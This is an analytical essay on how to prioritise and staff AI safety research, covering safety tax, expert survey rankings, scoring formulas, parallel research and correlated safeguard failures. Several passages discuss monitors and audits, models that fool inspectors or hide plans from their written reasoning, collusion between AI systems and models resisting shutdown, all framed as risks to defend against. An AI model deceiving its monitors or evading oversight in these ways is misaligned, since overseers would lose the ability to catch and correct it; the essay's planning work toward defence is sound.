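Lost performance is easier to compare with other costs if the planner converts it into computing cost. Suppose a safer model gives slightly worse answers but does as well as the original if it writes two answers and a program picks the better one. The company has to run the model twice, so the tax is 100% of its running cost. If the model needs four attempts on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, the average task takes 1.3 runs and the tax is 30%. (The post gives 40% for this case, but that includes the first attempt, which the company would have paid for anyway.)

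How much tax a developer will accept depends on what the model is for. The post suggests that even a 10% performance tax might be too much for a model sold to customers, who can switch easily, but that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do safety research inside a company, since they don't compete for customers. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. So a method whose tax is too high for a public chatbot may still deserve a high rank for internal research.

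Recent measurements mostly concern reasoning models, which developers train to write a chain of thought. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason made them less safe. Further training on either of two safety datasets restored safety but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. The dataset that restored more safety also lowered accuracy more.

Alignment training can also reduce the abilities of models without special reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Of the remedies tested, combining the weights of several models into one worked best, but a slight loss remained.

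Researchers have since tried to reduce the loss for reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts. One group got a better trade-off by using safety examples with shorter written reasoning, and another avoided changing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for verifiable results.

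*SAVeR$^2$* defines safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance compared with the model before safety training. This is clear and easy to measure, but it leaves out the staff, computing power and time a method requires. A method that takes three rounds of training could have no tax by this definition and still delay a release by weeks. An average score can also stay the same while the model gets worse at one skill and better at another.

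These results come from training that changes the model, so they don't apply to audits and monitors. A monitor can leave the model unchanged and still use a lot of computing power and raise many false alarms. To measure a monitor's overhead, a company could run a week of ordinary work with it and a week without it, then compare the computing bills, the number of blocked tasks and the time staff spent on alerts.

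The tax can also be negative, as *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues. For example, people on average preferred a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, because the original hadn't been trained to help them. But that compares an assistant with a raw model. Once every company sells an assistant, customers compare assistants with each other, and an extra safeguard may well have a positive tax.

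### Stronger models and unnoticed failures

A technique that works for three generations of models is worth more than one that works for only one. To estimate how long a technique will last, researchers can apply it unchanged to a series of increasingly capable models and compare the results. If they redesign it between models, they will be measuring their skill at repairing it.

Even a steady trend can mislead if none of the models tried to evade the technique. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) considered training an agent by reinforcement learning and then inspecting it with tools that show its internal workings. He thought inspection could plausibly catch an agent that had accidentally learned a slightly wrong goal, but would be unlikely to catch one actively trying to fool the inspectors. A planner should therefore ask for separate results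 on accidental faults and deliberate evasion. The decline in what monitors can learn from models' written reasoning shows how much one new model can change.

Whether anyone would notice a failure matters because a company can replace a safeguard it knows is broken. Suppose two safeguards are equally likely to fail, but staff would notice one failure after a week and the other after six months. The second failure would leave the company exposed about 26 times as long.

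The company can test this by planting known cases of sabotage every week, or by switching off part of a monitor without telling the people who rely on it, and recording how long they take to notice. It should run these tests only where nothing serious can go wrong. They cover only failures that somebody has thought of. A month without alerts can mean either that the model behaved well or that the monitor missed everything.

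Slow feedback has a similar effect. Hubinger discusses training a model to produce ideas that people approve of. If its persuasive but bad ideas take years to fail, the method may look much better than it is, whereas the fault would be obvious if they failed as soon as people tried them.

### When half a success is worse than none

An audit can still find problems when it is only half finished. A half-finished proof is worth little, and so is some half-finished security work. For example, if a company secures nine of the ten servers that hold a model's weights, a thief will attack the tenth.

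A few projects could leave people worse off if they succeed only in part. Hubinger's example is "STEM AI", a system trained only on science, engineering and mathematics. Since it wouldn't model people, it might be less able to deceive them, and it could produce huge economic benefits. But it couldn't help with alignment, which requires thinking about people. The project could meet its technical goal and still increase the danger, because its discoveries might make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer.

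To check for this, a planner can write down what each project would leave behind if it stopped a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and estimate the effect on risk at each point. Someone outside the project should do this, because project leaders tend to describe only the finished result. That person also needs to be strict about evidence, since people can imagine almost any safety technique backfiring. An objection should count only if the person raising it can say who would act differently because of the partial result, and how likely that is.

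### Published ways of comparing proposals

Hubinger judged his eleven proposals with two tests of alignment and two of competitiveness. A proposal passes the outer alignment test if people would like a model that pursued its training objective. It passes the inner alignment test if training would produce a model that pursues that objective. It is competitive in training if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead, and competitive in performance if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

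He used both pairs because it is easy to focus on one and forget the other. Doing nothing can't cause a disaster, but it doesn't reduce the risk from everyone else's AI.

One proposal can score very differently on the four tests. In "microscope AI", people train a model only to predict data, study what it has learned, and make the decisions themselves. Hubinger thought developers could probably train such models competitively, but he was less sure how easily people could extract the knowledge. The approach might work well for a few big decisions, such as those of a chief executive, but it would be far too slow for many small ones. It is also uncertain whether anyone can separate a model that only predicts from one that also plans.

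Hubinger judged the proposals but didn't rank them, and his list is in no particular order. For many proposals, he concluded that the answer to a test was unknown. That is reasonable for approaches nobody had tried at full scale, but a planner with a budget still has to choose between them.

Hubinger's tests leave out research time. A training method could be cheap to run and still take ten years to invent. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had accounted for research time by distinguishing performance, cost and date. A system does well on date if developers can build it sooner than competing systems, or not much later. Kokotajlo then showed that the best proposal depends on the kind of race.

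In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first project to reach a certain level improves so fast that it gains control of the future. A rival system that is twice as capable and half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In another, AI spreads through the economy over several decades, so cost and performance matter but the completion date hardly does. Kokotajlo thought that training advanced AI to share human values would be slow to get right but would sacrifice little performance, so it suits the gradual scenario. Training AI to imitate people and then scaling it up would be quicker but more expensive, so it suits the sudden one. He called these judgements "hot takes", so they are better as an illustration than as advice about either method.

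| Criterion | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | *Expert Survey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risk removed | Two alignment tests, but no estimate of a share | Not covered | Importance rating |
| Readiness in time | Training time only | Date | Progress possible within two years |
| Safety tax | Training and performance | Cost and performance | Not covered |
| Adoption | Only through cost and usefulness | Only through success in competition | Importance question takes it for granted |
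| Stronger models | Considered for each proposal | Not covered | Not covered |
| Unnoticed failure | Discussed for some proposals | Not covered | Not covered |
| Harmful half-success | Discussed for some proposals | Not covered | Not covered |

A planner should also write down how each technique is supposed to lead to a good outcome, because techniques for different plans may need quite different scores on tax and timing. If a company plans to use one powerful system for a limited task that protects everyone, it may need a large lead, but it can tolerate a slow and expensive system. If safe systems have to compete with unsafe ones in an open market, no single company needs a lead, but even a modest tax could make the safe ones lose. If governments hold back more dangerous AI, a system that only has to help people in the meantime can be well behind the frontier.

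### What 53 experts recommended

The largest of these comparisons is *Expert Survey*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The institute invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical work from a list of 105, grouped into 20 categories, and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. Fifty-three took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

Participants rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The promise score is the product of the two average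 ratings, with a maximum of 25.

| Rank of 76 | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
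| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| 60 | Analysis of features and circuits in networks | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6 or 7 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
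| 76 | Analysis of optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

The experts preferred practical tests and monitoring to theory. Nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, and traditional machine-learning theory is at the bottom. This supports starting with quick techniques, but the tractability question favoured them. It was about what $10 million would achieve in two years, and a programme that needs ten can't score well on that. The institute accepts this and separately lists areas that are important but look hard to advance with that money and time. Many concern security, such as controlling access to models, which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability.

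The exact ranks are unreliable because so few people rated each area. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it 5. If one had given it 3, the area would have fallen to sixth. Monitoring AI agents has firmer support, with nine ratings for each question and little disagreement.

An area can get a middling average rating because nearly all the experts give it a 3, or because some give it a 5 and others a 1. In the second case, a funder should find out what the enthusiasts know before turning the area down. The experts disagreed most about building AI systems whose design allows formal guarantees, which twelve people rated and which ranked 45th.

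Multiplying the ratings is also a problem because they measure agreement, not amounts of risk. Access control ranks 44th, ahead of protection against tampering at 48th. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4 instead of from 1 to 5, protection against tampering would score slightly higher than access control. A score of 20 also doesn't mean twice as much promise as a score of 10.

The institute left 29 areas out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability, so a missing area isn't necessarily a poor one. The missing areas include every area in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. They also include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, the ability that marks the end of the wait in all four planning scenarios.

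Roughly half of the participants who described themselves worked in academia, and only one worked mainly for a government. Participants may also have favoured their own fields, which the institute couldn't check because the answers were anonymous. One participant worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers build more capable AI, and the score includes no deduction for that risk.

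The survey covers only technical work on or around models. For security, Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* announces an agenda that the company wrote with the research institute RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. The agenda includes policy and cooperation between governments and companies. A planner could use either list to look for candidates they have missed, but should re-estimate readiness and adoption for each company and deadline.

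### A simple score

The value of a project can be estimated roughly by multiplying three numbers:

value = chance of being ready in time × chance of adoption × share of risk removed

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an audit method has a 90% chance of being ready and a 70% chance of adoption, and would remove 10% of the risk. Its score is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.10, or 0.063, so the planner expects it to remove 6.3% of the total risk. A verification programme has a 20% chance of being ready and a 30% chance of adoption, but would remove 60% of the risk. Its score is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.60, or 0.036.

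The audit comes first, but several single changes would make the scores equal.

| Estimate | Starting value | Value at which the two projects tie |
|---|---|---|
| Audit: ready in time | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Audit: adopted | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Audit: share of risk removed | 0.10 | 0.057 |
| Programme: ready in time | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Programme: adopted | 0.30 | 0.525 |
| Programme: share of risk removed | 0.60 | None; it would have to exceed 1 |

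Even a perfect verification method would lose to the audit if its chances of being ready and adopted stayed the same. Its supporters would therefore do better to make it faster or cheaper than to make it remove more risk. Small increases in both chances would be enough, since a 30% chance of being ready and a 40% chance of adoption would give the programme a score of 0.072.

The ranking also depends on how long the audit stays effective. Suppose it removes 10% of the risk from the present generation of models, 5% from the next and none from the one after, and each generation carries a third of the total risk. The audit then removes 5% of the total, and its score falls to about 0.032, just below the programme's.

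The safety tax affects the score mainly by making adoption less likely, so a planner who has already lowered the chance of adoption because of the tax shouldn't subtract it again. To account for unnoticed failures, the planner should lower the estimated share of risk removed if the company might rely on a broken safeguard for months.

The formula leaves out the value of unfinished work. The programme has an 80% chance of missing the deadline, but it might still produce useful proofs about the software around a model. If there were a 50% chance that developers would use these proofs, and using them removed 5% of the risk, this would add 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.02 and raise the programme's total to 0.056. If people instead trusted the incomplete proofs too much, and this increased the risk by the same amount, the total would fall to 0.016.

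### What multiplying the scores hides

Multiplication gives the right answer only if each number is conditional on the earlier ones. The chance of adoption has to be the chance that developers adopt the technique if it is ready, and the share of risk has to be the share it removes if they adopt it. People often estimate each number separately, which can make the product badly wrong.

Suppose a close race and a long wait are equally likely. In a close race, the verification programme is never ready and no company would adopt it. After a long wait, it has a 40% chance of being ready and a 60% chance of adoption. These chances average 20% and 30% across the two cases, the same as before, so the simple score is still 0.036. That score is too low because the programme is ready only in the cases where companies have time to use it. The correct score is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.072, which is double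 the simple score and higher than the audit's 0.063.

Dependence can also make a project worse than it looks. Suppose a careful developer creates 20% of the total risk and a careless one creates 80%. The careful developer is certain to adopt the audit and the careless one has a 40% chance, so the average chance of adoption is still 70%. Weighting each developer's chance by its share of the risk gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%, which lowers the audit's score from 0.063 to about 0.047.

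Planners can avoid much of this error by scoring each project within each scenario before averaging the results. They should also ask which developers would adopt a technique, not just how many. This takes more work than filling in three columns of a spreadsheet, but is worth doing at least for projects whose scores are close.

### Why the highest scores may not make the best set

A project's score measures what it would add if the planner did nothing else. Suppose a second audit method has an 80% chance of being ready, has the same 70% chance of being adopted, and would remove the same 10% of the risk. Its score is 0.056, so it ranks above the verification programme, which originally scored 0.036.

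But suppose the second audit finds exactly the same failures as the first, and the same developers would adopt both. Then it helps only if the first audit is late. If delays to one don't affect the other, there is a 98% chance that at least one is ready, and together they score 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.10, or about 0.069. The second audit adds less than 0.006 of that. The programme would add nearly all of its 0.036, because it mostly prevents failures that the first audit misses. The two projects with the highest scores therefore make a worse pair than the first and third.

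A ranking can undervalue a project that helps other projects. A collection of realistic sabotage attempts removes no risk by itself, so it would score zero, but without it a company may never learn that its monitor doesn't work. The projects with the highest scores could also all fail for the same reason.

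## Dividing people, money and compute

A ranking of projects shows which one to start with, but not how many people to put on it. The first few people on an audit team write the obvious tests, while the twentieth may spend most of the week checking other people's work. To divide a team well, a planner has to compare what one more person would add to each project.

### Equal value from the last person

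In an invented example, one more engineer would lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points on the audits and by 0.3 points on a proof programme. Moving an engineer from the programme to the audits gains 0.5 points and loses about 0.3. With each further move the gain shrinks and the loss grows, and the planner should stop when the two are equal. In the best division, the last person on each staffed project reduces risk by the same expected amount. A project should get nobody if even its first person would reduce risk by less than that.

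In symbols, let x be the share of the team working on a project, and let f(x) be the fraction of the project's full effect that this share achieves. The project's weight, w, is the reduction in risk the planner would expect if the whole team worked on it. The planner wants to maximize the total of w × f(x) across all projects. At the best division, w × f′(x) is the same for every project with staff, where f′(x) is the rate at which f(x) rises as the share grows.

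A project's weight should count only the scenarios that leave time for it. Half of the probability in the four planning scenarios lies in the long wait. A programme with a 60% chance of finishing during a long wait, and no chance in the other scenarios, has a 30% chance of enough time. If it would remove 40% of the risk, its weight is 0.40 × 0.30, or 0.12. (This assumes that developers adopt whatever is ready. If they might not, the planner should multiply by the chance of adoption too.)

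### A worked split for a team of twenty

Suppose a project's effect grows with the square root of its staff, so four times as many people achieve twice as much. If a project has x people and weight w, adding a person increases its weighted effect by about w/(2√x), since the slope of √x is 1/(2√x). The best division makes this increase equal for every project, which means each project's share of the team is proportional to the square of its weight.

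If the quick technique would remove 10% of the risk with the whole team working on it, and would be ready in every scenario, its weight is 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the programme. Dividing the team in proportion to the squares of these weights, 0.0100 and 0.0144, gives the programme 0.0144/0.0244, or 59% of the team, which is about twelve people out of twenty.

If the programme's chance of having enough time is halved to 15%, its weight falls to 0.06 and its share to 26%, or about five people, so it loses more than half its staff.

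| People on the programme, out of 20 | Risk removed if it has a 30% chance of enough time | Risk removed if it has a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| 12 | 15.6% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 15.4% | 10.2% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 6.0% |

Small departures from the best division make little difference. An even split is almost as good as the best one under the 30% estimate, and about 0.4 percentage points worse under the 15% estimate. A planner who can't decide between the two estimates can use their average, 22.5%, which gives the programme 45% of the team. Putting everyone on the project with the higher score would be much worse.

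The square root is only a convenient assumption. If the value of extra people falls faster, so that the effect grows with the logarithm of team size, the shares are proportional to the weights, and the programme gets 55% or 38%. If it falls more slowly, so that the effect grows with the three-quarter power of team size, the shares are proportional to the fourth powers of the weights, and the programme gets 67% or 11%. To find out which curve fits better, a planner could ask each project's leader what the team would do with two more people and what it would drop with two fewer. The second answer is probably more reliable, since leaders have a reason to exaggerate what extra staff would achieve.

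The example also treats the total risk as equally large in every scenario. If the long wait carried only half as much risk as the other scenarios, the programme would remove 8% of the average risk instead of 12%, and its share would fall from 59% to 39%. So a planner who agrees with Greenblatt that AI is more dangerous if it comes soon should put more people on quick techniques than they would based on the probabilities alone.

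### Projects that need a minimum team

Some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. Say the programme's first six people only build and maintain tools, and the people after them reduce the risk. If there is a 30% chance of having enough time, the programme should get fourteen people instead of twelve, and the whole team removes 13.1% of the risk.

At a 15% chance, the best division that includes the programme removes 9.8% of the risk. Putting all twenty people on the quick technique removes 10%, so the programme should get nobody. A token team of three would be worse still, because they would never finish the tools and the other seventeen would remove only 9.2% of the risk.

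A threshold for success has a similar effect. If a proof is useful only when complete and takes fifteen people to complete, the planner should provide fifteen or find another project. A funder who divides a budget equally among eight such programmes may leave all of them with too few people to finish.

The threshold applies to the programme's total support, though, and other funders may already have paid for most of it. If they have paid for thirteen of the fifteen people needed, funding the last two decides whether the proof gets finished. A funder can avoid paying for a programme that never gets big enough to work by offering money on the condition that others cover the rest.

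### Separate budgets for people, money and compute

The planner has to apply the rule to each resource separately. One team may have plenty of engineers but only enough compute to run half its audits, while another has spare compute and nobody to study the results. Both could achieve more if the first team traded an engineer for some of the second's compute.

How scarce a resource is depends on the time available. In three months, a company can reassign staff and redirect compute, but it can't train many new researchers. A funder with five years can pay to train them. In a close race, then, a funder may achieve more by helping experienced researchers work faster than by paying for courses.

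Some compute should stay in reserve. In the earlier audit example, each round of training had a 50% chance of producing an aligned model. Compute for two rounds would be enough about 75% of the time, and compute for four rounds about 94% of the time. If a company commits all its compute at the start and its model fails the audit, it has to either release that model or take compute from another project.

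### When to try several approaches at once

A planner who has chosen to support proofs or audits must still decide whether to try one method at a time or several together. Nelson (1961) analysed this choice for military technology in *Uncertainty, learning, and the economics of parallel research and development efforts*. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) goes through Nelson's main example and adds an alternative that Nelson left out.

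An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests have a 40% chance of showing that a design is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and then finish a good design, or a poor one if none is good. Scherer's alternative is to build one prototype at a time, moving on if the design is poor but accepting the third whatever the tests show.

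| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype more than pays for itself because it raises the chance of at least one good design from 40% to 64%. Trying designs in sequence is cheapest but slowest. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the air force $1 million, which makes trying three designs at once the best strategy. If a month's delay cost less than about $0.5 million, trying them in sequence would be best.

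The saving depends on cheap prototypes and informative tests. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel projects when the desired advance is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, prototypes cost little compared with the whole system, and early work can remove much of the uncertainty. If the tests in the fighter example couldn't distinguish good designs from poor ones, a second prototype would add $10 million and save no time.

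Safety techniques often have to be ready by a deadline. Suppose there are three monitoring methods, each of which takes one team four months to try and has an independent 40% chance of working. In six months, a single team can try only one method, so its chance of success is 40%, while three teams working at once have a 78% chance that at least one method works. In twelve months, a single team also has a 78% chance, and it needs less than eight months of work on average because it can stop when a method succeeds. The three teams would use twelve team-months in total.

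Pursuing methods in parallel is worth more in a close race than when there is plenty of time. Sequential work becomes more attractive if one method's failure shows how to improve the next, and parallel work becomes more attractive if teams can share useful discoveries as they go.

A mixture of parallel and sequential trials is often best. Scherer modelled a search in which each trial had a 1% chance of success, and found that spreading the trials over two years was much more profitable than running them all in the first. Extending the search to three or four years added little. For a safety team, this suggests running a batch of small pilots, then using the results to choose a second batch. It would probably be a mistake to run ten methods to completion, or to test them one at a time for five years.

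The atomic bomb project shows that early rankings can be unreliable. American authorities backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, at about $100 million each, and took four of them into production. According to Scherer, the order in which the five seemed promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. However, the bomb is a famous success that had an enormous budget, and Scherer knows of no systematic evidence on how widely planners use parallel approaches.

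The air force needed only one aircraft from the fighter programme, but an AI developer can use two successful monitors together if they catch different things. A second success can therefore be useful in safety work, which strengthens the case for parallel work.

Long programmes fit Nelson's conditions less well. Two weeks of testing may show that an interpretability method can't find a planted lie, but two years of work on a theory of goals may reveal little about whether the theory will succeed. A planner could still start several such programmes, but shouldn't expect early results to show which one will succeed.

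### Work that has to start early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered when an hour of work does the most good. His main reason for waiting is that people are "nearsighted" and see distant dangers less clearly than close ones, so early research may address the wrong problem, or one that somebody else would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

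Other work is worth more if it comes early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early saves more effort than correcting it later. Someone who learns a skill early can use it for longer, and recruits can train other recruits. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement might eventually produce a hundred hours of work, though he warned that rapid growth could change the movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

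Whether a researcher should spend time training newcomers depends on how far away the deadline is. Suppose a researcher spends six months training four newcomers, who then each do half as much work as the researcher. After nine months, the five of them have done as much research as the researcher would have done alone, and after a year they have done 50% more. If the deadline is six months away, the group will have done no research by then.

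Ord's last reason for starting early is "serial depth", which means that some work must be done in stages, one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If research is like this, adding people near the end won't make up for a late start. Ord was less certain about this factor than about the others. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

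In 2014, experts' median estimates for human-level AI were 2040 or 2050. Ord therefore recommended that the field spend the next decade mostly on setting its course, improving its skills and growing, and do more of the direct research in later decades. That decade is over, and his own median for transformative AI is now 2038. By his 2014 argument, direct research should now take a larger share of the work.

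Ord still doesn't want everyone to choose projects that finish within a year or two. *Broad timelines* argues that people who work on advanced AI probably undervalue projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. His example is Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he adds that if a longer project had ten times the impact, that would easily outweigh the chance that AI arrives first.

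It is hard to know in advance which projects will have ten times the impact. Giving What We Can succeeded, but most new organisations don't grow the way it did. A funder could give a new research institute a small first grant and base later grants on whether it attracts good researchers. This follows Nelson's advice to keep the early stages cheap.

### Whether alignment researchers' work adds up

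The square-root example assumes that extra people always help a programme at least a little. Some alignment researchers doubt this. They argue that four times as many skilled people wouldn't finish the job in close to a quarter of the time, because newcomers with their own ideas tend to start new programmes instead of advancing existing ones. If every programme needs decades, starting ten of them doesn't produce a solution sooner.

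Others reply that nobody knows how long each research direction will take. If each new direction has an independent 10% chance of succeeding within five years, trying ten gives a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. It would then be sensible to spread researchers across many directions, and they could move to the best ones later.

Both sides could be right about different limits. Pursuing more directions improves the chance of a quick success, but only if at least one of them can succeed quickly. If no direction can succeed in less than three years, the chance of finishing in two is zero however many people join.

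People also disagree about why researchers spread out. One explanation is that the problem is so open that people can make progress only by following their own intuitions. Another is the field's culture, in which researchers enjoy inventing their own concepts and get credit for it. In a university department, reviewers would push them to build on earlier work. If culture is the main reason, funders could change it by paying people to check, combine and extend existing results.

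Different people's contributions probably combine more easily in work on quick techniques than in ambitious research. Ten people can write audit tests for the same model, and a new test is useful alongside the old ones. For an ambitious programme, a funder could ask the researchers which results by other people they used in the past year. If they can name several, a larger team may help. If not, the same money would probably do more good as a few small grants to people with different ideas. Those grants should start early because hiring more people later won't make up for the lost time.

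### Why one researcher need not copy the whole field's division

The best division between ambitious work and quick techniques describes the field's total effort. People usually produce more if they specialise, so even if the best division is 59% ambitious work and 41% quick techniques, a researcher shouldn't spend three days a week on proofs and two on monitors.

Suppose one researcher can write ten monitor tests or prove two small theorems in a month, and another can write four tests or prove two theorems. If they each spend half their time on tests and half on theorems, they produce seven tests and two theorems in total. If the first writes only tests and the second proves only theorems, they produce ten tests and two theorems.

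The same reasoning applies to timelines, as Delaney argued. Ord says in his interview that preparing for one date isn't a mistake, as long as people don't treat that date as certain or let everyone else make the same bet.

Specialisation works only if people know roughly what others are doing. Suppose ambitious research is 50 people short and 200 researchers read the same article about the shortage. If 150 of them move, they create a new shortage elsewhere. Funders can reduce this problem by announcing how many places they will pay for, and before changing fields, researchers can check whether others have already moved.

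A laboratory's safety lead has less freedom to specialise than a funder. If a funder neglects audits, the company may still do them, but if the lead neglects them, nobody outside the company can do them without access to the model. So the lead has to cover the work that only insiders can do before adding research that a university could also do.

### When several safeguards fail together

The allocation example adds the risk removed by the quick technique to the risk removed by the programme. Adding them is roughly right if the two prevent different failures and don't depend on the same assumption. It can be badly wrong when several layers of protection are meant to back each other up.

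Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of sabotage attempts. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attempts get past all three. Now suppose half of each safeguard's misses have one common cause, such as a model that hides its plans from its written reasoning. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attempts, but the common cause defeats all three in 5% of attempts. About 5% therefore get through, which is about 50 times the rate the company calculated by assuming independence.

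A fourth safeguard with the same weakness and the same 10% miss rate would leave the total miss rate at about 5%. One that missed half of all attempts but didn't share the weakness would cut the total to 2.5%, so a planner who ranked the two by detection rate alone would choose the wrong one.

A company can check whether its safeguards fail for the same reasons by running them all on the same planted attempts. If three safeguards each miss 100 out of 1,000 attempts, and their failures are independent, about one attempt should get past all three. If 50 do, the company's staff should work out what they have in common. Several teams should write the attempts separately, because one team's attempts may all have the same blind spot.

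Safeguards can fail together for reasons unrelated to a model's behaviour. An executive who wants to match a rival's release might cancel an audit, shorten a monitoring trial and postpone a security upgrade on the same day. Three monitors built from copies of one model may also miss the same things. A planner can list the assumptions behind each project, then check which projects would still work if a given assumption were false. If most projects depend on the same assumption, the planner should move some people to methods that don't.

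### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven ways of building or training safer AI with seven conditions in which they might fail. Their list of techniques covers several approaches:

- In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers. In learning from AI feedback, another model does this using written principles.
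- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals to pursue in the world.
- In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

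The first condition is that developers won't or can't accept a high safety tax. The others are extreme or sudden gains in capability, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, emergent misalignment, tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do, and dangerous generalisation from training to new situations. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely.

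| Technique | Conditions in which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | All except a high safety tax and collusion | None |
| AI feedback | All except a high safety tax | None |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | All except a high safety tax | None |
| Debate | All except early deception and possibly a high safety tax | Safety tax |
| Representation engineering | Early deception, dangerous generalisation | None |
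| Scientist AI | High safety tax | Capability gains, collusion |
| Iterated amplification | High safety tax, dangerous generalisation | None |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap, but they have nearly the same weaknesses. All three may fail under the same five conditions, so a company that combines them has less protection than it would from three methods with different weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those weaknesses, but they are expensive or likely to perform worse, so a company in a race may not use them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop them instead.

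They are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. In their table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition to which both methods are clearly vulnerable. But nobody has shown that debate works as part of training a leading general-purpose model. The methods may also be hard to combine, because debate assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, while most current models learn the bulk of their abilities first.

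The analysis supports spending some money on techniques whose weaknesses differ from those of the techniques already in use, even if the new ones are less reliable. It also supports more work on generalisation, because every technique except Scientist AI may fail there, and keeping some methods in reserve. For example, a small team could maintain an alternative training method for models that start to resist shutdown, without the expense of using it on every model.

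However, these ratings are a poor basis for exact percentages. Dung and Mai made them by reading and reasoning about the techniques, and describe the exercise as exploratory. A condition counts if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so of two techniques with the same mark, one might fail in 2% of cases and the other in 80%. They might also fail on different occasions. Joint failures were what mattered in the 10% example, and the table does not estimate them.

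The paper also contradicts itself in places. Its text treats iterated amplification as possibly vulnerable to deception and collusion, which would raise that method's count from two conditions to four. The text also counts extreme capability gains as a definite weakness of Scientist AI. In the closing discussion, representation engineering has one weakness instead of two. The paper leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, so a planner can't use it to judge whether audits and monitors would fail together. The company has to test that itself, using planted failures.

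### How the field divides its effort

A planner who controls a small part of the field should look at how everyone else divides their work before applying the rule. *PSA*, a forum post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, argues that very little research directly tries to work out how to align superintelligent AI. Most other safety work aims at that result indirectly, for instance through better monitoring or policy. The post takes no position on whether this is a good division and accepts that people can reasonably disagree about which projects count as direct.

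An older post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, complained more strongly that there were only about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine-learning capabilities, and that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people. It also said that many of the 300 did theory with little connection to real models, and that most of the others did loosely related work or developed techniques that would predictably fail on superhuman systems. These numbers are useful only as history, since Anthropic alone has now announced that it is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety projects.

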